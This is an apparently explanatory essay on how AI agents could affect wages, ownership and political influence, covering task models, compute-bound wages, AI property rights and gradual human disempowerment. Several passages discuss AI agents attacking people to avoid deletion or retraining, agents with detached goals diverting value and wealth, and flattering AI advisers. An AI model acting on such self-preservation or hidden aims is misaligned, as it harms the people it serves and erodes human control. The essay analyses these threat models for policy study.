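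Workers can bargain for much more before the owner installs an agent than afterwards. Suppose the agent that costs $50,000 a year to run also costs $30,000 to install. Before installation, replacing the buyer would cost the owner $80,000 in the first year, so she can get $60,000. After installation, the agent costs only $50,000 a year and her wage falls to $45,000. The owner may also need the buyer to explain which suppliers are reliable before the agent can do the job well, and she loses that bargaining power once she has explained it. Strikes also lose much of their force if agents can keep the firm running.

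Even an agent cheap enough to replace the buyer could leave both sides better off. When the agent costs $30,000, the owner's profit rises by $40,000, from $30,000 to $70,000, and the buyer's income falls by $30,000, from $70,000 to the $40,000 she can earn elsewhere. If the owner compensated her with $35,000 a year, each would be $5,000 better off than before. But the owner has no financial reason to offer this unless the buyer or her union can block or delay the change, so she or the union would need to get the agreement while she is still hard to replace.

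## What would happen to wages if AI could do nearly all work?

When the kitchen firm could replace its experienced buyer with an agent, her pay was still protected because she could earn $40,000 elsewhere. If agents could do nearly every job, other employers' offers would change too, so economists would have to model the whole economy to predict her wage.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

A machine usually takes over only part of a job. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), Autor, Levy and Murnane therefore shifted the study of automation from occupations to tasks in 2003. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed this into a model in which firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

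In the task model, automation affects wages in three ways. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which reduces the demand for labour (displacement). Production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more labour for the tasks that people still do. And new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is then 60%. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the labour share falls to 50%, and total wages rise only if output grows by more than a fifth. Automation that replaces people but barely raises output, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, lowers wages. If 25 new tasks that only people can do then appear, people do 75 of the 125 tasks and the labour share returns to 60%.

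New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) argues that past automation removed tasks at one level of thinking and created tasks at the level above. AI agents are now starting to coordinate other work, and manufacturing has no obvious level above that. If AI could do nearly all work, it could probably do most of the new tasks too.

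Averages can also hide large losses for some workers. In research that *Agent Manufacturing* summarises, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation tends to replace people in tasks that pay them more than they could earn elsewhere. They estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980.

### Has the labour share been falling?

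The labour share of income has fallen in the United States, but not in the other rich countries with comparable figures. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official American data in which the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. A second American series, which measures pay as a share of GDP, shows a slower decline of about 0.1% a year from 1954 to 2019. In Japan, Britain and nine other European countries, the average labour share rose by about 0.06% a year between 1995 and 2021.

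Some economists still describe the labour share as roughly stable. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), for example, cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that new tasks have roughly offset automation over long periods. "Roughly stable" is a fair description of the eleven other countries and a tolerable one of the slow American series, but it doesn't fit a fall of more than nine percentage points in 32 years.

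Automation is only one possible cause of the American decline. Economists have also blamed globalisation, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growing market power of large firms. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) cites research that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and to higher markups (the gap between prices and costs). These figures stop in 2019 and 2021, so they can't show the effects of generative AI since then.

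### Why pay would depend on the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends the task model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all the work people do, given enough computing power. He also assumes that computing capacity keeps growing without limit. (Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.)

He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming enormously expensive. He suggests it might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

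AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose growth requires both engineering and nursing, and AI does all the engineering while people do all the nursing. Engineering could expand with the supply of computing, but nursing could grow only as fast as the number of nurses. Nursing would become more and more valuable until it was worth using AI for nursing too.

Once AI can expand all the bottlenecks, more computing produces proportionally more output. If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

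$$Y=A\left(Q+\sum_s \text{CEU}_s H_s\right)$$

Q is the amount of computing, and A is the output that one more unit of it produces. H_s is the number of people with skill s. CEU_s is the amount of computing needed to replace one of these people in the task that is hardest for a computer. A person with skill s therefore adds as much output as the computing that could replace her, and in a competitive economy she earns A × CEU_s.

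Suppose a unit of computing adds $10 to output, and doing a nurse's work for a year takes 7,000 units. The nurse earns $70,000 rather than the cost of the electricity, because the computing that could replace her could produce $70,000 worth of something else. If the economy acquires ten times as much computing, each unit still adds $10, so her wage stays the same while output grows enormously.

The same limit applies to the wages of people who do supplementary work that hasn't been automated. If a potter earned more than the value of the computing that could replace her, replacing her would be profitable. According to Restrepo, people keep such work because there are already so many workers that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

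Wages can therefore rise while the labour share collapses. Suppose output is 100 and total wages are 60. AI then raises output to 1,000 and total wages to 70, with the same number of workers. Average pay rises by a sixth, but the labour share falls from 60% to 7%. If output then doubles and wages have reached their limit, the share falls to 3.5%.

The workers have lost power relative to everyone else, though they can buy more of most things than before. Houses by the sea may be an exception, because workers now bid for them with 7% of the country's income instead of 60%. Their work also matters much less to everyone else. In Restrepo's formula, if every worker stopped working, output would fall only by their wages, from 1,000 to 930. Today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

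Building enough computing capacity to replace human labor could take decades. Restrepo puts the world's current capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, the world would need 80,000 to 8 million times its current capacity to match eight billion people. If capacity doubled every two years, that would take 33 to 46 years. But AI may need much less or much more computing than a brain to do a person's job, so these figures are very rough.

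### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy would be at least as high as before. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could work as people did before AGI and produce 1% of what all workers used to earn. A competitive economy already uses its resources in the most productive way, so moving them can't raise total output. They must therefore already contribute, and earn, at least that much in the AGI economy.

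The proof covers only total wages, which could rise from 60 to 70 while the combined wages of half the workers fell from 30 to 10 and those of the other half rose from 30 to 60. The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the AI-free zone would need land and energy, which they might not be able to afford if the AI economy needed them too. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

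Some people would lose pay suddenly if firms could automate each task as soon as someone worked out how. For example, if only one kind of worker could do a bottleneck task, that worker might earn $120,000 one year and $50,000 the next, when AI became able to do the task with $50,000 worth of computing. If computing were scarce instead, firms would automate tasks gradually and wages would change without jumps. A particular worker's pay could still fall for a while, but total wages would keep rising.

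The weakest assumption may be that enough computing can replace anyone. Restrepo considers the objection that people want a human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor for that reason. Most parents probably wouldn't. But someone who wants to watch a person run a race, or to confess to a human priest, can't get that from a machine. If people always spent a tenth of all income on things that only people could provide, the labour share could not fall below 10%. In an economy that produced 1,000, wages would be at least 100 instead of 70.

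### Would people always have something to sell?

Many economists answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. Even someone who is worse than her trading partner at everything can gain from trade by doing the work where her disadvantage is smallest. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that labor will still have value.

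Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or plan 200 kitchens in an hour, while a person can write one report or plan four kitchens. In the time each takes to plan one kitchen, the AI could write half a report, but the person could write only a quarter of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in planning kitchens, even though the AI plans them 50 times as fast.

If an hour of the AI's time costs $10, it can plan a kitchen for 5 cents. Nobody will pay a human designer more than that, so one who plans four kitchens an hour earns 20 cents. With an hour's pay she can buy two AI reports at 10 cents each, whereas she could have written only one herself in that time. She gains from trade, as Ricardo's principle predicts, but she doesn't earn enough to live on. If an hour of the AI's time cost $1,000, she would earn $20 an hour. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases,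 so we can't use it to predict whether she earns a living.

Horses are a common counterexample to the argument that comparative advantage will protect human workers. They must have had a comparative advantage over engines in something, but they lost most of their work and their numbers collapsed. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok responds to this objection and notes that some critics accept his literal claim but disagree about how much human labour would be worth. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool to illustrate comparative advantage but acknowledged that the principle isn't enough to ensure that people flourish.

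The principle guarantees that trade leaves a person no worse off than she would be working alone. This is reassuring only if she could live by working alone, which would require land and tools. Restrepo's AI-free zone depends on the same condition.

### Could wages fall below what people need to live?

Matthew Barnett thinks wages will probably eventually fall below subsistence level, the minimum needed to stay alive. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he puts the chance at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years.

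He treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labour. In a standard model, output is

$$Y=A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c},\qquad a+b+c=1$$

L is labour (people and AGI together), K is physical capital such as factories and railways, W is land or another resource that nobody can produce more of, and A is the general level of technology. Competition makes the wage equal to the output added by one more worker, which is aY/L.

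Suppose a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AGI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 84%. Barnett thinks something like this could happen at first, because companies can add computers much faster than they can build railways. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would cancel the loss.

In the short run, wages depend on whether capital and technology keep up with the growing number of AGI workers. Barnett thinks they might, because AGI could speed up construction and research. But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AGI workers makes land and energy scarcer and pushes wages down.

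Human wages used to have a floor, because people who earned too little to eat died, and the smaller supply of labour pushed wages back up. AGI workers could keep working for whatever it cost to power them, even if that was too little for a person to live on. If they used the land people need to grow food, food could cost more than a person could earn.

The long-run argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but it gives little support for the 20-year figure. With the exponents above and no further progress in technology, labour and capital would have to grow about ten-trillion-fold before the shortage of land alone cut wages to a twentieth of their current level. Wages could fall faster if AI needed a resource that was hard to replace, because that resource would then take a growing share of income. But a crash within 20 years would more likely come from AGI arriving soon and growing faster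 than factories and infrastructure. Barnett calls his probabilities guesses, and they do not follow from the equation.

More capital has usually raised wages, so someone could also object that AI, which is capital and not labour, would raise them too. That may be true of tools that still need a worker, but Barnett's argument is about AI that does the whole job. He allows that regulation, or customers who prefer human workers, might keep wages up.

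People would not necessarily starve if wages fell below subsistence. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, but think most people would be much better off because they would have other income, such as returns on investments.

### What three newer models assume

Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labour share has usually been good for wages. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises when growth in output per worker more than offsets the fall in the share. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

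They estimate that the labour share is above that level in all twelve countries they studied. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They calculate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The estimate deserves less weight than the theorem, because it depends on the units in which they measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% fall in the labour share changes the wage by

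$$(\lambda\ln k-1)\,\%$$

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour of work. With λ at 0.6 and k at $180, roughly what their American estimate implies, the wage rises by about 2.1%. If they wrote the same capital as 0.18 thousand dollars, the wage would fall by about 2%, although nothing in the economy had changed. This happens because the formula holds the level of technology fixed while the labour share changes, and what that means depends on the units.

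Their result also assumes competition. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if the labour share falls because large firms use their market power, wages should fall with it. Even under competition, they prove only that wages are highest at some labour share. If the share fell below that level, wages would fall too unless capital per worker also grew.

In Wossnig's simulation, the labour share depends mainly on how many new tasks appear for people. Machines do half of all tasks at the start, and about 95% of routine tasks and 99% of cognitive ones by the end. The labour share settles at about 40% if people get no new tasks, at about 60% if new tasks balance automation, and at 67% in the most favourable case. Wossnig chose how strongly new tasks offset automation rather than estimating it from data, so this range is not a forecast.

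In Wossnig's model, people keep 40% of income even when machines do almost everything. Wossnig assumes that people and machines complement each other within each kind of work, so the few tasks left to people become more valuable as machines multiply. Restrepo instead assumes that enough computing can do any task that becomes too valuable, so labour's share of income falls towards zero in his model.

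Many people can also be out of work when the labour share is 40%. Wossnig divides the same total wages among fewer workers. He finds that around half the workforce would be unemployed if there were no new tasks and most displaced workers lost their jobs. If new tasks balanced automation and fewer displaced workers lost their jobs, unemployment would settle between 10% and 20%. He also assumed the share of displaced workers who lose their jobs.

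*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies what happens as AI approaches doing every task. "Breakaway" is the point at which income from machines and AI generates enough savings to fund further automation. Until then, automation relies partly on workers' savings, so it can reduce its own funding by cutting their pay. After breakaway, it no longer needs workers' savings. Automation can even fund itself while reducing total output, if it moves enough income from workers to the owners of machines and AI.

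Workers' total income can rise or fall in this model. If the share of tasks that need people falls from 10% to 1%, workers' total income falls unless better tools and growth in the rest of the economy make each remaining task pay at least ten times as much. Adding AI workers raises people's pay if the two are different enough to complement each other, and lowers it if they are close substitutes. Edhan and Hellman do not estimate which is true. They assume that people and AI are never perfect substitutes, which allows wages to keep growing forever, unlike in Restrepo's model.

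Edhan and Hellman also distinguish tasks from jobs. A job needs a person as long as AI can't do at least one of its core tasks. If the tasks that AI can do are spread randomly across jobs, the share of jobs that still need someone is:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs with 1 core task | Jobs with 5 core tasks | Jobs with 20 core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
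| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Jobs with many different tasks therefore last longest, and most of them disappear late and quickly. Near full automation, the number of jobs and total labour income both fall along with the share of tasks left to people, so average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise. Someone who looked only at the wages of employed people could miss that most people no longer had jobs.

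## Could people keep economic power without wages?

People can get an income from what they own as well as from wages. A retired couple who own shares and rent out a flat can live well without working. If AI agents did nearly all the work, people might similarly live on income from owning the machines. The experienced buyer at the kitchen firm could lose her salary and still be comfortable if she owned part of the company that supplies the purchasing agents.

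Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, raises the possibility that people could keep economic power without wages. He is responding to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence once nobody needs their labour. Davidson asks who would receive the money that people no longer earned.

If agents are property and earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If agents earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more agents. If agents still earned a lot, governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. In an economy that produces 1,000 units a year, of which agents earn 600 and human owners 400, even a 50% tax on the agents would move 300 units to people, who would then have 700.

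Davidson concedes that this income would not reach everyone, since only "a small fraction" of people own much capital. He expects economic power to become highly concentrated, but argues that humanity as a whole would not lose it. He guesses that every human losing power after developers had solved alignment is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

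Even if his argument is right, most people could therefore end up with no income. If one person in a thousand owned everything, humans would still receive all the income, but the other 999 would get none of it. They would also struggle to catch up. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises an argument that AI would take over even the founding of companies and that everyone would have equally good AI investment advice. Everyone's capital would then grow at the same rate, so a family with a hundred times its neighbour's wealth would always remain a hundred times richer.

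*Capital in the 22nd Century* is gloomier, because the best returns increasingly come from private companies that ordinary savers can't buy into. In its example, the sultan of Oman can invest in the AI company xAI, but an American can't do so directly through a workplace pension. The essay adds that poor countries have usually caught up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive, and that full automation would end this way of catching up.

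### Would owners keep up with the economy?

People who own a share of every company should get a share of all growth, but Kulveit doubts that they could own such a share during a radical change in technology. In a reply to Davidson, he points to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares people in an AI economy to landowning aristocrats in the Industrial Revolution.

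The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. Land had been the main form of capital, but the new wealth came from factories, railways and mines. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. The landowners also didn't know what their land was worth to a manufacturer. Suppose a field earned £100 a year as a farm and £1,000 as the site of a mill. A landlord who knew only about farming might rent it out for £100, and the mill owner would keep the other £900.

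The essay argues that even a small loss of this kind adds up. If existing owners keep 99% of the economy in each round of growth and newcomers get 1%, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. In the essay's view, existing owners capture less than half of the new value, so the decline would be much faster.

The aristocrats' decline is a good reason to doubt that today's shareholders will own the future economy, but it doesn't show that AI will own it. The mill owners who displaced the aristocrats were people, and the law allowed them to keep what they earned. If the law doesn't let agents own anything, the wealth that existing shareholders lose will go to the people who found or finance the new companies. Davidson also replies that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capital funds do now. Legal limits on who may buy into private companies would restrict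 many of these investors, but they would probably restrict agents too. So far, this history supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth better than Kulveit's prediction of general disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case about control, arguing that AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complicated for people to oversee. Shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and usually step in only to prevent the worst abuses. An owner whose agents run a thousand businesses would be in the same position as the kitchen firm's owner, who could not follow her agents' forty-thousand-line log.

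Davidson's main answer is that truthful AI advisers could explain what was happening. But he also describes a future in which this fails, which he finds more convincing than he expected. Companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. To compete at all, people have to use agents that divert more than 99% of the value to the agents' own aims. People still legally own everything, so agents don't need property rights to take most of the benefits of ownership.

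Owners also depend on courts, registries and police to enforce their claims. This would matter more in future because people would have nothing else to live on. Davidson doesn't see why it would matter more, since owners already depend on these institutions. But a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may not be able to buy food. If everyone lived on dividends or state payments, a single change in the law could leave them all in the pensioner's position.

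Income can also keep arriving in a person's name after they lose control over it. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs from around the thirteenth century, when the king had a real say in what they charged and how to spend the money. The king now has almost none. Someone replied that British kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another. That is a fair objection to using the monarchy as a model of gradual loss, but the king still has palaces and a large income, so the example does show how much wealth a person can keep after losing control of the institutions that provide it.

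### When agents own property

An agent that owns property can pay for its own computing, hire people and keep running after its developer has lost interest. Its customers would influence how it earned money, because they could buy elsewhere, but they would have no influence over how it spent that money. If it had a detached goal, it could sell good kitchens for decades and use the profits for something that no human wanted.

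In this illustrative example, agents start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 15% a year while people's grows 5%. In the last column, a tax takes half of the agents' gains, so their wealth grows 7.5% a year.

| Years from the start | Agents' share without the tax | Agents' share with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 49% | 3% |
| 75 | 90% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

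Without the tax, agents own half of all wealth after about 50 years. By then, people have lost a great deal of relative power but are more than 11 times as rich as at the start. They could still lose in absolute terms if agents used their half to outbid people for land or energy. With the tax, agents take about 195 years to reach half.

The second figure holds only if the tax revenue doesn't add to people's wealth, for example because they spend it all. If they invested it instead, the agents would never own more than a quarter. At that share, the tax would add 2.5% a year to people's wealth, which would then grow by 7.5% a year, as fast as the agents'.

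This example depends on the gap between 15% and 5%. Davidson would say that people with good AI advisers could earn 15% too. But the gap could also come from spending. If both groups earned 15% and people spent two thirds of their return on food, houses and holidays, their wealth would grow by only 5%. An agent with a distant goal might spend almost none of its return. The gap may also close before the century is over, since an economy can't grow by 15% a year forever.

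In an online discussion of the essay about aristocrats, one reader argues that a falling human share would be much less troubling if the handover were peaceful and gradual and AI agents deserved control over the future as much as human children do. This argument could justify people's loss of power, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep it. It also requires agents whose interests matter morally, which is a much stronger condition than having goals.

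### Would legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if the law let advanced agents own property, make contracts and sue anyone who wrongs them, as corporations already can. They base this on human safety rather than the agents' welfare. The agents they are concerned with have different goals from people, can reason strategically and are roughly as capable as humans.

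Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An agent that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to do so before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with invented payoffs:

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents attack** | 1,000 each | agents 5,000, people 0 |
| **Agents hold back** | agents 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

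This game between people and AI agents is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking raises the attacker's payoff from 3,000 to 5,000. If the other side attacks, attacking back raises it from zero to 1,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Threatening to punish the agents doesn't help, because an agent that already expects to be deleted has nothing to lose.

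Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be deleted is too fragile to solve the problem. In their example, people still exploit the agents but treat them better, so agents get a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. Agents then prefer obeying to fighting, which would bring them 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the agents alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if there were only 3,999 to divide, no split would work, because agents need more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. People might also revoke the right later, since it lowers their payoff.

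The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But they can make small contracts that a court could enforce. For example, an agent might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack brings 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

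Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In these cases, each side could also do the other real harm and had something the other wanted.

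The argument has several weak points, some of which Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. It needs a relationship with no fixed end, because an agent that knew which trade would be the last would have no reason to keep the peace after it. It also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades, but with their numbers even slight impatience can make peace the worse choice. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000. Peace is the better choice only if the loss of value is below 0.06% a trade. That limit is about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, which seems achievable, but only 0.06% a year if they trade yearly.

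Even if both sides are patient, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. So either the gains have to be large or the two sides have to trust each other already.

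How much people and agents gain from trade depends on what people have to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, which ensures that people can gain from trade but doesn't guarantee large gains for anyone. If a typical trade with people were worth 0.003 to an agent instead of 3, the agent would need about 1.7 million trades to match the gain from an attack. People's best source of bargaining power is their ownership of the computers agents run on, which they could lose by selling those computers to the agents.

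The model also leaves out agents strong enough to overpower humanity, which might have little reason to compromise. Agents allowed to keep their earnings could use them to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, and point out that fines can deter an agent with property, as they can a company. But property rights also allow the agents' share to grow in the example above. The proposal might therefore prevent a war while making a gradual loss of human influence more likely.

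*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* recommends almost the opposite, that people prevent agents that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs from emerging. Davidson similarly wants a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company unless there is strong evidence that the AI is aligned. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Salib and Goldstein accept that banning dangerous agents might be wise if it were feasible, and ask what to do if such agents appear anyway. Giving these agents property creates a risk for little benefit while people can still prevent them, but if people can't, trade is probably better than a fight that both sides would lose.

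### What each remedy would secure

IPPR's *Owning the Future* points out that ownership carries rights to both income and control over how businesses are run. Remedies for lost wages often provide income but little control.

Broad share ownership could give people an income without wages. Davidson suggests that governments use taxes on AI to give everyone money, require people to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People couldn't then sell their shares in a bad year and be left with nothing, and the state wouldn't have to redistribute income every year. At a 5% return, a person needs $800,000 of capital to receive $40,000 a year. For 300 million people that is $240 trillion, roughly eight years of American output today, so such a scheme could replace wages only after AI had made the economy much richer.

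A shareholder with one vote among 300 million has almost no say. She also can't pressure the company by threatening to leave, as the experienced buyer once could with the kitchen firm. If she sells her shares, somebody else buys them and the company loses nothing.

A public fund can combine those small votes. Norway's government invests its oil and gas revenue in a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at thousands of company meetings. Under Norway's budget rule, governments should, over time, spend only the fund's expected return, so the capital lasts. The fund is good evidence that a state can hold wealth for its citizens for decades. But Norwegians influence it through elections, and most of them also work and pay taxes. The fund invests mainly in listed companies, and in 2024 the government declined to let it invest in private equity. A fund with that restriction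 could miss much of the growth if the best AI companies stayed private.

Taxes on capital raise money without giving citizens any say in what companies do. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that, without extraordinary generosity from the rich, a steep tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global, because owners could otherwise move their wealth to a country without one. A tax on computing would be easier to collect in one respect, because large data centres are hard to hide. But companies could build new ones abroad, and the tax would fall on a hospital's AI system as well as on an agent with a detached goal. Either tax could slow the growth of agents' wealth, but it would also make peaceful trade less attractive to them. If a tax took half of an agent's gain from each trade in Salib and Goldstein's model, the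 agent would need 3,334 trades instead of 1,667 before peace was worth more to it than an attack.

Dividends pay people directly. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to about half the amount set by the usual formula. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget, so Alaskans had no enforceable right to a particular amount. Most of them could absorb the cut because they received the dividend in addition to wages.

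Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose their economic power without wages. If people live on payments from the state, and the state no longer relies on taxes from their work, it gains economic leverage over them. Dividends would provide an income but make people more dependent on the government.

Cash-transfer trials provide evidence about the effects of receiving an income without working for it, but not about depending on a government for that income. In an American trial run by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month, so the payments didn't lead most of them to stop working. But employers still needed workers, and the recipients knew when the payments would end. No trial has tested what people could do if nearly everyone relied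 on such payments and a government decided to cut them.

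## Would people keep political influence if nobody needed their work?

If a government cut the payments that everyone lived on, people could vote against it or protest, but a strike would achieve nothing because nobody would need their work. Votes and protests might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to people largely because they need their taxes, work and cooperation. AI could remove that need even if no agent ever tried to seize power.

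### Why institutions serve people

The argument begins with the claim that the economy, culture and the state all now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees this will continue.

People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions can't run without human labour and thought. A dictator who never holds an election still needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

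Nobody can directly test whether people would lose political influence if their work were no longer needed, but history gives the idea some support. Von Knebel (2026) explains in *Tearing at the Seams?* that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when rulers needed large armies and higher taxes. Employers also came to depend on educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to elites. Von Knebel notes that the schooling explanation is weakened by the fact that the benefits took decades to arrive and any one factory owner gained little. He also doubts that fear of revolution was the main reason elites shared power.

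Kulveit and colleagues then describe how AI could end this dependence. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies has less need for a productive, educated population. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, people might need another AI system to find out what their rights were. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator with an army and police force of drones and robots designed to be totally loyal. Insiders or foreign hackers could take over such a force, so even the dictator might not be safe.

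AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. Media companies earn money by holding people's attention, whether or not this benefits the audience, and AI could make the companies much better at it. Harmful ideas used to need people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers usually lost out to healthier rivals. AI systems could keep such a movement going even if it ruined its human followers.

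A culture can lose influence while it flourishes. Kulveit and colleagues point to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

This decline might start before AI replaces anyone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams do better work but let the assistants' values shape it, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still hold the jobs.

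The last two claims are that losses in one area cause losses in the others, and that together these losses could leave people permanently disempowered.

### How one loss could cause another

Suppose a country requires a person to approve every large company purchase, and its kitchen firms and other manufacturers employ 2,000 buyers to do this. Each buyer costs $50,000 a year more than an AI agent, so repealing the rule would save the firms $100 million a year. They spend $5 million on lobbying and on advertisements about cheaper kitchens. The buyers' union has $1 million to spend, from dues of $500 a member.

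The legislature weakens the rule so that it covers only the largest purchases, and the firms replace half the buyers with agents. The firms now save $50 million a year, while the union's income has fallen to $500,000. The government also collects more tax from the firms' profits and less from the buyers' wages, so it has more reason to listen to the firms the next time they ask.

The loop does not necessarily speed up. The firms can gain only the remaining $50 million of savings, and if they again spend 5% of that, they outspend the union by five to one, as before. The danger grows if they use their savings to campaign against rules that protect other workers, or to persuade the public that human approval is old-fashioned.

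Kulveit and colleagues reason about this loop but do not measure it. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, so a rich industry can delay rules for a long time without preventing them. But those governments still depended on the taxes and work of the people who became ill from smoking.

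*A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation* (Balcázar, 2025) models a similar contest, in which firms and workers each decide how much to put into politics instead of production, for example through lobbying and campaign contributions. Balcázar finds that the outcome depends on whether automation adds more machines, as robots do, or makes workers' skills less valuable, as he expects of AI. The trade-off between politics and production also suggests some reason for hope, because people who earn less from work give up less when they spend time on politics. Displaced workers might therefore campaign harder, even with less money.

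Attempts to repair one institution can weaken another, as when state payments replace wages. A government could also restrict manipulative AI content, but it would then have more control over what citizens learn about the government.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why the connections between the economy, culture and the state wouldn't help people keep their influence, since all three start out serving people reasonably well. For example, people who kept their wealth could use it to protect their influence over culture and the state. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper Davidson is discussing, replies that the connections could either protect or weaken people's influence, and that the most worrying change might be cultural, if people came to believe that they should hand power to AI as fast as possible.

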